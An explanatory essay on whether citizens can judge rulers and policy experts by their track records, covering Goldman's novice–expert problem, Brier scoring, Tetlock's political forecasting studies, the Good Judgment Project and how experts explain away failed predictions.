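# Judging rulers and policy experts by their track records

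## What a track record is supposed to show

A track record is the set of a person's or system's past predictions, decisions and results, which other people treat as evidence of how good the next ones will be. Employers, investors and patients routinely rely on such evidence. Citizens need it when several candidates for office all claim to know best, and they must decide which one to believe while knowing less than any of them. The obvious test seems to be the candidates' past conduct: what they predicted, what they decided when they held power, and how things turned out. Researchers have tried versions of this test on political forecasters, national leaders and central banks, and the same question now arises about AI systems to which governments might give some of their authority.

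### Why rule by the competent needs a test

The test matters most to defenders of epistocracy, a system that gives people political power according to their knowledge or competence. The philosopher Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, formed the word from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. The idea goes back to Plato, and in the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill proposed a milder form, with extra votes for the better educated. Estlund sees an advantage in Mill's choice of the educated over the wise, because anyone can check a degree, whereas people who agreed that the wise should rule would still face "a serious problem about how to identify them". But education is an imperfect substitute for wisdom. Estlund's "demographic objection" is that educated people may share some other trait, such as a prejudice common in their class, that damages their judgement as much as education improves it.

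Past performance looks like a more direct sign of merit. Landa and Pevnick (2025), in *Political Meritocracy and Democracy*, describe proposals in which officials enter a bureaucracy by examination and rise when their superiors judge that they have performed well, for instance in promoting economic development. Defenders count a strong record in office among the signs of merit that few people would dispute. But Landa and Pevnick point out that the demographic objection also applies to performance in lower office. A provincial governor may have raised output through a ruthlessness that would do great harm in a head of state.

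It is less obvious that ordinary citizens must be able to apply the test themselves. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, thinks they need not, since a bureau of experts could identify competent people. (Kogelmann doubts epistocracy because of motives. An examination can test what people know, but examinees can lie about whether they want to do right.) But somebody has to choose the bureau's staff, so citizens would still have to judge who is competent to serve on it. Estlund also assumes that political authority needs a justification that the people under it could not reasonably reject, and a ranking that only experts can follow is unlikely to meet that standard. Whether non-experts can recognise experts is therefore a political question as well as a philosophical one.

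### Goldman and the novice–expert problem

Plato raised the difficulty in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave it its modern form as the novice–expert problem: the difficulty of telling which claimed expert to trust when one lacks the expertise oneself. A novice, in Goldman's sense, either has no opinions on the subject or has too little confidence in them to use them as a yardstick. When two claimed experts disagree, such a person cannot simply work out which of them is right. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that remain:

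- the experts' arguments, including how well each copes with the other's objections;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by people able to judge expertise, including formal credentials;
- signs of interest or bias;
- past track records.

Most ways for a novice to choose between two experts have limits. A polished speaker can win a debate without knowing more. Agreement counts for little when people are copying one another, so a guru's thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. Credentials have the same weakness because they also rest on agreement. Checking for bias may not settle the matter, since both experts may have something to gain. Goldman suggests that track records "may provide the novice's best source of evidence".

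Goldman argues that novices can check an expert's past answers, even in a field where they could not have worked out the answers themselves, because the difficulty of a statement depends on where and when a person stands. For ordinary people in the year 2000, the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130 was esoteric, meaning that they could only guess whether it was true. On the day itself, anyone in Santa Fe can look up and see, so the statement becomes exoteric, or open to everybody. Someone who repeatedly makes such predictions correctly must have some way of knowing that other people lack, and a novice can conclude this without learning any astronomy. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are very many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine from tens of thousands. Novices can then extend their trust to the people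 whom proven experts train and vouch for.

Goldman's other examples are repairs. A novice watches a specialist treat a faulty air-conditioning system and sees it recover "faster than untreated systems do". The comparison with untreated systems matters because a repair involves a claim about what the expert's action changed, and to check that claim the novice must know what would have happened without it. The novice can check an eclipse prediction just by waiting for the date, since the eclipse happens whoever predicts it.

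Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people use Goldman's criteria and that the criteria are sensible, but denies that a novice can apply them deeply enough to settle a real dispute. If new brake pads work well, the driver has evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but almost none that the old pads needed replacing. The driver could compare notes with friends, but they drive in different conditions and styles, and a fair comparison would need a large sample of drivers randomly assigned to mechanics, which is a job for an expert. Levy argues that people instead extend trust they already have, for example from a university they respect to the scientists it employs. People who start out trusting the wrong institutions do this just as conscientiously.

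Levy's argument applies to disputes that last, not to cases like the eclipse. Where anyone can read the record, people have usually read it already and the dispute has ended. Politics has many lasting disputes. Grundmann, in *Experts*, goes further and places politics, along with history and biology, outside the predictive fields in which a layperson can use a track record. That seems too strong, since people do forecast elections, which have dates and winners. But an election forecast covers only a small part of what a citizen wants to know about a future ruler, and for the rest Levy's example of the mechanic fits better than Goldman's example of the astronomer.

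### A simple model of a ruler's record

One line of arithmetic helps to locate the trouble:

*observed outcome = ruler's contribution + circumstances + chance*

The outcome is whatever admirers or critics point to, such as growth, a fall in crime or victory in a war. The ruler's contribution is the part of the outcome that would have been different with someone else in charge. Circumstances are conditions the ruler did not choose and an observer could in principle describe, such as world oil prices or a predecessor's debts. Chance is everything else, such as the weather on the morning of a battle.

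Suppose an economy grew by 3% a year under some prime minister. The prime minister might have added one percentage point and circumstances two. Or the prime minister might have subtracted one point while circumstances added three and luck added one. Growth is the same in both cases, but the prime minister helped in the first and did harm in the second. Simply adding the parts also makes a track record look more informative than it is, because a leader who does well in a crisis may do badly in quiet times. Even a perfectly measured contribution would then be a poor guide to the next term. Five difficulties follow from the equation even if the parts do simply add up.

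A ruler's contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under another ruler in the same country over the same years. The second outcome is a counterfactual, a term that also covers what would have happened if someone had made a different decision. Counterfactuals can't be observed. Goldman's novice can look at machines that nobody repaired, but nobody can see how France would have fared under the losing candidate. The size of the contribution also depends on which alternative ruler is used for comparison. A president may have done better than the defeated rival would have, but worse than an average politician would have.

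The natural substitute is to compare different rulers, but this introduces confounding, the mixing of a ruler's effect with other causes that act at the same time. If growth was 3% under one leader and 1% under another, the two-point gap reflects differences in their circumstances as well as their contributions. Comparing more leaders may not help. If voters tend to remove governments during recessions, new governments will tend to take office shortly before a recovery and, as a group, look more skilful than they are. Random assignment would break the link between leaders and their circumstances, as it would for Levy's drivers and mechanics, but countries don't choose their leaders at random.

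Chance would matter less if rulers faced the same choice many times, since good and bad luck cancel out over a long series, but most rulers make few decisions of any one kind. Huang's *Track Records* uses a computer simulation to show how much harm a short record can do even when everyone reads it without error. The simulated agents estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Some process the evidence more accurately than others, and all can see how well everyone's past predictions have scored. In the early rounds, the agents with the best records had merely been lucky, and it took about 50 tosses before good records generally went with accurate beliefs. When agents adopted the opinions of those with the best records from the start, the lucky agents' opinions spread, and the group ended up less accurate than one whose members ignored one another. Agents who waited until the 51st toss before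 taking advice did much better. Huang allows that a coin is far simpler than a government, but this simplification makes track records look more reliable than they are in politics, because few heads of government will ever face 50 comparable decisions.

Attribution, the assignment of credit or blame for an outcome to a particular person or policy, would remain a problem even without those three. "The ruler's contribution" is shorthand for the work of ministers, officials, legislators and advisers. Even a perfect study showing that a school reform raised literacy might not settle whether the credit belongs to the minister who announced it, the official who designed it or the earlier government that trained the teachers. The people who assign credit or blame often have a stake in the result. Levy notes that rival experts commonly call each other's successes fabricated or irrelevant, and rival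 politicians have at least as much reason to do so.

The last difficulty is that people disagree about which outcome to observe. Levy's example is the dispute over COVID lockdowns, which probably prevented many deaths from the disease but probably also slowed the economy and harmed people through isolation. Counting only deaths does not settle such disputes. After the 2008 recession, one group of researchers estimated at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another estimated more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries. But there is also evidence that total mortality tends to fall in recessions.

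### The surgeon and the prime minister

A surgeon who has performed 500 similar operations comes close to the best case for a track record. Hospitals can estimate the counterfactual by looking at other surgeons' patients, and can reduce confounding by adjusting for how old and how ill the patients were. Over 500 cases, much of the luck averages out. A team shares the work, but one person is plainly in charge, and nearly everyone agrees that the patient should be alive a month later. A prime minister who has led a country through one war has none of these advantages. Nobody fought the same war under a different leader. The enemy, the allies and the inherited army all shaped the result, and so did luck, which can't be averaged out over a single war. The generals will claim credit for a victory, and some citizens will think that the country should never have fought.

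Even surgeons are hard to judge by their results. In June 2013 the National Health Service in England published individual surgeons' death rates for the first time. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* recounts that critics doubted whether surgeons performed particular procedures often enough for the figures to identify the bad ones, and that heart specialists disagreed about how much a surgeon can affect a patient's risk of dying. *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons* pooled 21 studies of operations on the pancreas, with 6,727 patients, and found that on average 3.1% died in hospital or within 30 days. A surgeon who performs 50 such operations a year would need a death rate more than five times the average to be identified as an outlier with only a one-in-a-thousand risk of a false accusation. With 500 operations, a standard binomial calculation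 puts the threshold at a little under twice the average, so a surgeon whose death rate is one and a half times the average would still usually escape notice. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* cites a study by Quinn and colleagues of 2,724 physicians in 51 Illinois hospitals, in which the median reliability of individual scores was 0.1, on a scale where 0 means that the differences between scores are all noise and 1 means that they are all real.

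Some public offices resemble a surgeon's job more than others. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) describes a contrast the philosopher Carlo Martini drew between two committees of economists. The Boskin Commission, which the US Senate set up in 1995 to reassess how the country measured inflation, had one complicated task and performed it once. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee meets several times a year to pursue an inflation target the government sets. Its members make a series of similar decisions with a stated aim, which most ministers never do.

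### Predictions, decisions and results

The five difficulties are more serious for some kinds of record than for others. All five apply to records of results, such as growth figures and wars won, and politicians most often campaign on results.

Judging a ruler's decisions means judging whether the ruler chose well given what anyone could have known at the time. A commander who attacks with a four-in-five chance of success may have chosen well even if the attack fails, and one who wins on a reckless gamble still chose badly. This method removes the effect of luck, but the judge has to reconstruct what the commander knew, often from papers that the government itself holds, and must understand war well enough to say what a sensible person would have done with that information. Levy's objection applies in full here, because a novice can see that an attack failed but not whether it was a mistake.

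Predictions are the easiest to score, provided that the forecaster made a definite statement with a date and had no power over the event. Rulers often do have such power, as when a finance minister who forecasts growth also writes the budget. Conditional predictions are hard to score for a different reason. "If we cut taxes, growth will rise" can't be scored if taxes aren't cut, and if they are cut and growth rises, we still don't know whether it would have risen anyway. Both problems are avoided when outsiders forecast events that will clearly either happen or not. The forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from political experts and scored were largely of this kind. But such forecasts are far removed from the work of governing or advising, since a person may foresee a war accurately and have no idea how to prevent it.

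## Tetlock's study of political forecasts

In the 1980s Tetlock watched American political advisers learn almost nothing from the rise of Mikhail Gorbachev. Conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent and liberals that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and both sides made excuses when events went against them. Tetlock recalled in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007) that these excuses prompted him to start scoring political forecasts, a project that tenure made possible. It ran for almost twenty years, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, reissued in 2017 with a new preface.

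### How the study worked

Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, including journalists, economists, foreign policy specialists and intelligence analysts. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field. Many were wary of taking part, so Tetlock had to promise them anonymity (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*).

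The basic question offered three outcomes, often the status quo and a change in either direction. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives two examples. An expert might have to say whether a government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three outcomes, so seven points meant a probability of 70%. This left little room for vagueness, whereas someone who says that a coup "might happen" could mean anything from 10% to 90% and can claim to have been right whether or not it happens.

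Tetlock puts the number of forecasts in the study at 28,000, and Tetlock and colleagues put it at about 29,000, but *The dismal performance* (2010) gives 82,361. The larger total seems to count every probability separately. A question with three outcomes produces three probabilities, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450. If some questions had only two outcomes, that would explain the small remaining gap. By either count, each expert answered roughly 100 questions on average.

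Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with several others. A "chimp" gave each of the three outcomes a probability of 33%. Berkeley undergraduates represented people without special knowledge. He also used simple rules, such as predicting that the recent past would continue, and more elaborate statistical models that estimated how a quantity depends on its own past values and those of other quantities.

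These comparisons largely avoid confounding, because an expert and a simple rule can answer the same question about the same election.

### Scoring a probability

A single probability is rarely right or wrong. If a forecaster gives a government a 70% chance of surviving and it falls, the forecast may still have been sensible. Over many forecasts, though, it is possible to measure how close the probabilities came to events. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and what happened:

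*Brier score = average of (p − y)²*

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. (Some researchers double these numbers, as Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) do in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, so that saying 50% earns 0.5.)

Squaring the gap penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21. Saying 50% worsens it to 0.25, and saying 100% worsens it to 0.30.

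The Brier score reflects two abilities, calibration and discrimination, and a forecaster can have either without the other. Calibration is the ability to give probabilities that match observed frequencies, so that events called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

Two hypothetical forecasters estimate the chance that each of ten governments will fall within a year. Five of them fall. The cautious forecaster says 50% for all ten. The bold forecaster says 90% for five governments, four of which fall, and 10% for the other five, one of which falls.

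| | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 50% for all ten | 90% for five, 10% for five |
| Share that fell | 50% | 80% of the first five, 20% of the others |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.01 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The calibration error is the average squared gap between what a forecaster said and how often it happened. For the bold forecaster that gap is ten percentage points in both groups, and 0.1² is 0.01. Discrimination measures how far the groups differ from the overall rate of 50%. The bold forecaster's groups are each 30 points away from it, and 0.3² is 0.09. The parts add up as follows:

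*Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination*

Uncertainty depends only on the events and equals the share that happened times the share that didn't, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The bold forecaster's score is therefore 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.17. Forecasts of 80% and 20% would have removed the calibration error and lowered the score to 0.16. The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which governments are in danger.

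Tetlock's chimp, which gives each of the three outcomes a 33% chance, is in the same position as the cautious forecaster. Exactly one outcome happens on every question, so a third of the chimp's forecasts come true and it is always perfectly calibrated. Experts could beat it only on discrimination, and each time they gave a probability near 0% or 100%, they risked losing on calibration what they had gained on discrimination.

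### What the scores showed

Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's radio programme, that the book's major finding was overconfidence: when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened only about 70% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who says 90% about events that happen 70% of the time gets an average Brier score of 0.25, the same as one who always says 50%. The first forecaster correctly judges that the events are likely, but exaggerating how likely cancels the whole benefit to the score.

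Collins reports that the experts barely outperformed chance, though they did much better than the Berkeley undergraduates. Among the experts, those with more years of experience did no better, and neither did those forecasting in their own specialty. Atanasov and Himmelstein, who collected correlations from Tetlock's book, list one of only 0.09 between how relevant experts thought their expertise was and how well calibrated their forecasts were.

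Even the simple rule that the recent past would continue predicted events better than the experts did, partly because people expect too much change in the short term. The more elaborate statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), describe experts as struggling to beat simple extrapolation in stable periods and random guessing in turbulent ones. Extrapolation fails when a regime suddenly collapses, but an expert does better only if they predicted which regime would collapse and roughly when.

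The better experts did differ from the worse ones in their way of thinking. Tetlock borrowed a contrast from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had taken it from the Greek poet Archilochus's line that the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs have a grand theory, which may be Marxist or libertarian, and confidently extend it to new subjects. Foxes distrust grand theories and combine ideas that may conflict. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. Political ideology made no such difference, nor did optimism or pessimism.

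Foxes also learned more from surprises. Tetlock asked experts in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view of the world was right, and how likely if it was wrong. He used their answers to calculate how much each expert should revise their beliefs once the outcome was known. According to Collins, foxes revised theirs by about 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by 19%. Some hedgehogs revised theirs in the opposite direction.

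Foxes do not necessarily have good judgement. The correlation between thinking style and calibration was 0.35, which accounts for about an eighth of the variation between experts. In data from a later tournament, Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation of 0.09 between the fox–hedgehog measure and accuracy. Foxes also did badly in an exercise that divided possible futures into many detailed scenarios. When asked about the break-up of Canada, they gave the scenarios probabilities that added up to 2.09 on average, instead of 1. After they corrected the totals, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'.

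Hedgehogs' forecasts are more useful when averaged. Their average was about as accurate as the foxes' average, because extreme mistakes in opposite directions cancelled out. Individual hedgehogs also correctly predicted some dramatic events, such as civil war in Yugoslavia or Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, but they made many equally dramatic predictions that failed, including a global depression. Someone who hears only about the Yugoslavia prediction will greatly overrate the person who made it.

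This selective hearing matters because most citizens hear from experts through the media. Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation of 0.33 between fame and overconfidence in Tetlock's study. This is evidence against the hopeful view, which Tetlock described in Project Syndicate, that newspapers and broadcasters compete for good experts and weed out the bad ones. Tetlock's explanation is that a producer choosing between an expert who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who thinks that probably nothing will change will usually invite the first. Many famous experts could still be careful, since the correlation is only 0.33, but novices can't treat fame as a summary of someone's record.

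### Were the experts no better than chance?

Many readers took a simpler message from the book. In a *New Yorker* review quoted by Tetlock's publisher, Louis Menand wrote that professional pundits "are no better than the rest of us" and that the book's best lesson is to think for yourself. During the campaign over Britain's European Union membership, the politician Michael Gove cited the findings as a reason to doubt the experts who opposed leaving.

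The study does not support that advice. The undergraduates, who did far worse than the experts, were the study's closest match to ordinary citizens, not the perfectly calibrated chimp. A citizen who relies on instinct instead of experts may be moving from the middle of the ranking to the bottom. The study does favour a simple statistical rule over experts.

The experts differed in forecasting skill, which their average doesn't show but anyone choosing an adviser needs to know. Experts who discriminated well on short-range questions tended to do so on long-range ones (a correlation of 0.44), and those who discriminated well inside their specialty tended to do so outside it (0.31). If they had all been guessing, both correlations would have been near zero.

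The economist Bryan Caplan argues that even the average makes experts look worse than they are. As Collins recounts the objection, Tetlock helped the chimp by asking hard questions and offering only sensible answers. Growth of a million per cent was not an option, for example, so nobody could lose points by predicting it. If Tetlock had asked whether the army would seize power in Switzerland, the experts would have said almost certainly not, while a chimp choosing between yes and no would have said 50%. With enough questions like that, the experts would have beaten the chimp easily.

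Caplan is right about the chimp comparison, because how far experts beat chance depends on which questions the researcher chooses. The study therefore can't give a general measure of how much experts know. But as Collins points out, simple rules still beat the experts on the same hard questions. Comparisons between foxes and hedgehogs also remain valid, because both groups answered the same questions. Tetlock and Mellers also defend the use of hard questions. They argue that governments don't spend tens of billions of dollars on intelligence agencies to hear that things will probably stay as they are. Governments want advice most when they suspect that something is about to change. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that experts are nevertheless very good at asking questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options.

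Another objection is that the experts weren't really trying. They filled in a survey, probably often off the top of their heads, and because they were anonymous, a bad score would embarrass nobody. Tetlock and colleagues largely concede this. They write that the study "was not designed to incentivize optimal performance", and it had no public winners and losers. It measured how experts usually forecast, so somebody had to organise a contest to find out how well people could do it.

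### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the contest from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams forecast the same events. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions were about events between a month and a year ahead, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so these forecasters had no easy questions either.

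Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of all daily forecasts. By Tetlock and colleagues' figures, it beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. The largest gain, about 35% over a plain average, came from a statistical method that averaged people's forecasts and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1. Recruiting better forecasters, training them and having them work together each added roughly 10%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* originally credited one of the project's results to its superforecasters, and later corrected this to its best method of combining forecasts.

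The superforecasters are nevertheless the project's most important contribution to the study of track records. At the end of each year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams. Some of the experts it consulted expected this to fail because, out of thousands of contestants, a few will have a very good year by luck alone, and their scores should fall back toward the average the next year. Such a fall, called regression toward the mean, would have shown that the good records were mostly luck.

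Mellers and colleagues (2015) report that the superforecasters kept up their accuracy for two years, over hundreds of questions on many subjects. In the second year they beat the accuracy goals that IARPA had set for the fourth year. Superforecasters have since become the usual standard for human forecasting. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had reached parity with them, a claim that Dominus (2026) examines in *The Copier Line*.

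But the project also gave the superforecasters a flattering title and excellent teammates, and working in teams improves accuracy. These advantages could have offset some regression toward the mean. Tetlock and colleagues recognise the problem and propose testing how superforecasters would do without the label and how ordinary forecasters would do with it.

Results from the wider group of participants suggest that skill persists but luck also matters. Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between forecasters' rankings in one season and the next. In prediction markets, where participants bet on events and the project ranked them by their earnings, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.18. A forecaster's ranking in one season therefore helps predict their ranking in the next, but not precisely.

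These findings concern events less than a year away, but many government decisions matter for decades. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose subjects that change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can improve long-range forecasts on some subjects. However, a record of 25-year forecasts takes 25 years to complete, and most of the forecasters will have retired by then.

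### How many forecasts reveal skill

A short record is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%, and one forecaster always says 50% while a second always says 60%. When an event happens, the second forecaster scores 0.16 against the first's 0.25 and is ahead by 0.09. When it doesn't happen, the second scores 0.36 and is behind by 0.11. On average the second forecaster scores only 0.01 worse per question, but luck moves the gap up or down by about 0.10 each time.

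Over *N* questions, the effect of luck on the average gap shrinks to 0.10/√*N*. After 100 questions it is 0.01, as large as the difference in skill. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calculates that a forecaster who is ten percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. For the same 16% risk of error, an observer needs only 25 questions if the worse forecaster is 20 points off, but 400 if the worse forecaster is 5 points off. The calculation assumes that events are independent. Ten questions about the same war provide much less evidence than ten questions about different countries.

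Picking the best of a large crowd is harder than comparing two people. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of about 100 questions and found that the winner was less likely than one would expect to be among the few most accurate contestants. With many contestants, somebody with mediocre judgement who makes bold forecasts will probably score well by luck. A prize for first place makes this worse, because contestants who are slightly behind near the end have a reason to exaggerate their probabilities in the hope of winning.

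The usual standard for finding exceptional forecasters is about 100 scored questions. One of the project's superforecasters gives that figure in a post about *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* and says it took nine months of formal forecasting to build such a record. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions and keep the top 2%.

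Telling good forecasters from bad ones takes fewer questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite an analysis of 515 participants in the Good Judgment Project that randomly split each person's questions into two sets, averaging about 21 questions each. Accuracy on the two sets had a correlation of 0.75. A standard formula for the effect of lengthening a test implies a reliability of about 0.93 at 100 similar questions. That is far above the median of 0.1 for the Illinois physicians, although the comparison somewhat favors the forecasters because both sets came from the same period and working conditions. As a rough guide, a few dozen questions can identify poor forecasters, about 100 can identify a group of very good ones, and it may take several hundred to tell which of two good forecasters is better.

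Researchers have looked for ways to identify skilled forecasters sooner. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock present one such scoring method in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, which they circulated in 2023 and published in *Management Science* in 2025. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues proposed a related technique, proxy scoring, in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*. It scores forecasters before the outcomes are known by measuring how close each comes to the crowd's combined forecast, which is usually fairly accurate. When two forecasters were compared after 30 questions, the one with the better proxy score turned out to be more accurate about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

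Proxy scoring penalises a person who is right when the crowd is wrong, which is a drawback for anyone choosing an adviser. Goldman's warning about the guru's followers applies here too.

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that its designers say explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. The test combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions, and a superforecaster who wrote a post about it notes that it identifies the worst forecasters better than the best. There is still no good substitute for identifying the best by recording many of their dated probabilities and waiting for the outcomes.

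## How experts explained away failed predictions

People can use a forecaster's score to decide how far to trust them, and the forecaster can learn from it by giving up a theory that has led to bad predictions. To find out whether experts did this, Tetlock went back to many of them once the outcomes were clear and asked what they now believed. He published the results in papers in 1998 and 1999 and in a chapter of *Expert Political Judgment*. Most of the experts who had been wrong admitted that their prediction had failed but had hardly changed their minds about the theory behind it. Tetlock calls the arguments they used to defend the theory "belief-system defences".

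### Who kept their confidence

The experts specialized in history and international affairs, and some of their predictions failed badly. In 1988, some expected the Soviet Communist Party to become more authoritarian over the next five years, but by 1993 it had lost power and the Soviet Union no longer existed. In 1988 and 1989, others expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue or grow harsher, but in 1994 South Africans of all races voted it out.

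The more confident the experts had been, the more likely they were to use defences when they turned out to be wrong. Those who defended themselves strongly tended to stay as confident as before, while those who offered no strong defence tended to become less confident.

Tetlock also measured the experts' need for closure, a wish for definite answers and a dislike of open questions. The experts rated their agreement with eight statements, such as one about making important decisions quickly, and answered an open question about whether the twentieth century had to be as violent as it was. Two raters, who knew neither the hypotheses nor who had written the answers, scored how well each answer dealt with causes that worked against each other. Experts with a high need for closure scored lower and used the defences most. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World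 Politics*, a 2002 book chapter on this research, describes overconfidence and clinging to old beliefs as general tendencies among the experts, but stronger in those who liked simple explanations and firm conclusions.

These are correlations, and Tetlock warns against treating every defence as an excuse. An expert who correctly blames bad luck for a failed prediction should keep the theory, but will look stubborn in the data.

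### The seven defences

The 1999 paper describes five defences, and in the book Tetlock lists seven. All of them are sometimes correct.

An expert may say that the conditions of the forecast were never met. Jeffrey Sachs, an American economist who advised the Russian government in the early 1990s, hoped that rapid market reform would bring recovery, but Russian output fell for most of the decade. Sachs has since argued that Western governments never provided the aid and debt relief the plan required. This is a reasonable reply, because reform without aid is a poor test of a prediction about reform with aid, and Sachs had asked for the aid at the time. An expert who first mentions a condition after the failure has a much weaker case.

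Other experts blame an outside shock. In January 2020 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.3% that year, but it shrank by about 3% because of COVID. The pandemic would have ruined the forecast whatever theory of growth the Fund's economists held, so the failure is little evidence against their theory. But someone who thought the Soviet system could survive any crisis can't excuse that mistake by blaming a crisis for its fall.

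Some experts said that the event they predicted had almost happened. Those who had expected a more authoritarian Soviet Union pointed to August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power and, they argued, nearly succeeded. Those who had been wrong about South Africa said that their predictions could easily have come true without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela.

If the event still seems possible, an expert can say it will happen later. In 1970 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik published an essay asking whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. The country lasted seven years past that date, so admirers can say Amalrik was right but early. But he had expected a war with China to bring the country down, and allowing more time doesn't make that part of his theory correct. The wait can also last decades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues note that some of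 Tetlock's long-range questions could not be fully scored until 2022.

A more sweeping defence is that nobody can predict such events. In 2003 the economist Robert Lucas said that his profession had solved the problem of preventing depressions "for all practical purposes". Critics held this against him after the financial crisis of 2008. Lucas replied in 2009 that no model would ever forecast sudden falls in asset prices like those that came after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. He may well be right, but if experts can't foresee such crashes, they had little reason to be confident that none would come.

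Experts may also argue that they made the safer error. A Cold War analyst who overrated Soviet strength could say that underrating it would have been more dangerous. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) discuss a modern version in their reply to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb, who gives priority to warnings about risks to whole systems, even if that means many false alarms. If a catastrophe would cost a thousand times as much as preventing it, prevention is worthwhile whenever the probability is above one in a thousand. At a probability of 1%, a warning is therefore justified even though 99 out of 100 such warnings will be followed by nothing. This does not justify inflating the probability, because an analyst who believes that the chance is 1% can say so and still recommend precautions.

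Finally, an expert can say that the outcome was improbable and proves little. Before the American presidential election of 2016, the website FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29% chance, and its editor, Nate Silver, could fairly say afterwards that events with that probability happen often. This argument was weaker for the *Huffington Post*, whose model gave Trump about 2%.

Testing the bad-luck defence requires a series of forecasts. A well-calibrated expert who makes ten predictions with 80% confidence should expect two to fail. If the events are independent, five or more will fail only about 3% of the time, so an expert who blames bad luck for five failures in ten is probably overconfident.

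A forecast can also be defensible and still too confident. The political scientist Robert Jervis concluded that American intelligence agencies were reasonable but wrong to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch* quotes a passage from one of Tetlock's later books in which Jervis nevertheless finds errors that the agencies could have corrected. Correcting them would have made the agencies less certain.

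### "I was almost right" and "I was not almost wrong"

Experts who had made failed predictions were fond of close-call counterfactuals, which are claims that something else nearly happened. Tetlock asked about older history to see whether they liked such claims as much when the claims cast doubt on a favourite theory.

One theory was that whenever a state threatens to become too powerful, other states combine against it and restore the balance. On this view, Hitler was bound to lose. Tetlock asked experts to consider that Germany might have won the Battle of Britain if Hermann Göring had kept bombing British airfields and radar stations, or that the Soviet Union might have collapsed if the German army had exploited popular hatred of Stalin. The experts judged whether the initial change could have happened, whether it would have had the stated effect, and whether that effect would have changed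 world history much.

Experts who believed in the theory were more sceptical on all three points. They were least likely to deny that the first step was possible. Most often they accepted the story but said it made no difference in the long run, because other forces would soon have returned history to its course.

Experts who defended a failed prediction argued that a botched coup or the character of two politicians was enough to change a country's future, though experts defending a theory about the past had denied that even a German victory over Britain would have been enough. Tetlock found that hedgehogs, the experts with one grand theory, were especially likely to see the distant past as inevitable and the recent past, which included their own forecasts, as full of accidents. They also claimed credit for near misses that they would not allow their rivals. When Tetlock tried giving partial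 credit for near misses, hedgehogs gained the most because they had more misses, but only implausibly generous credit closed their gap with foxes.

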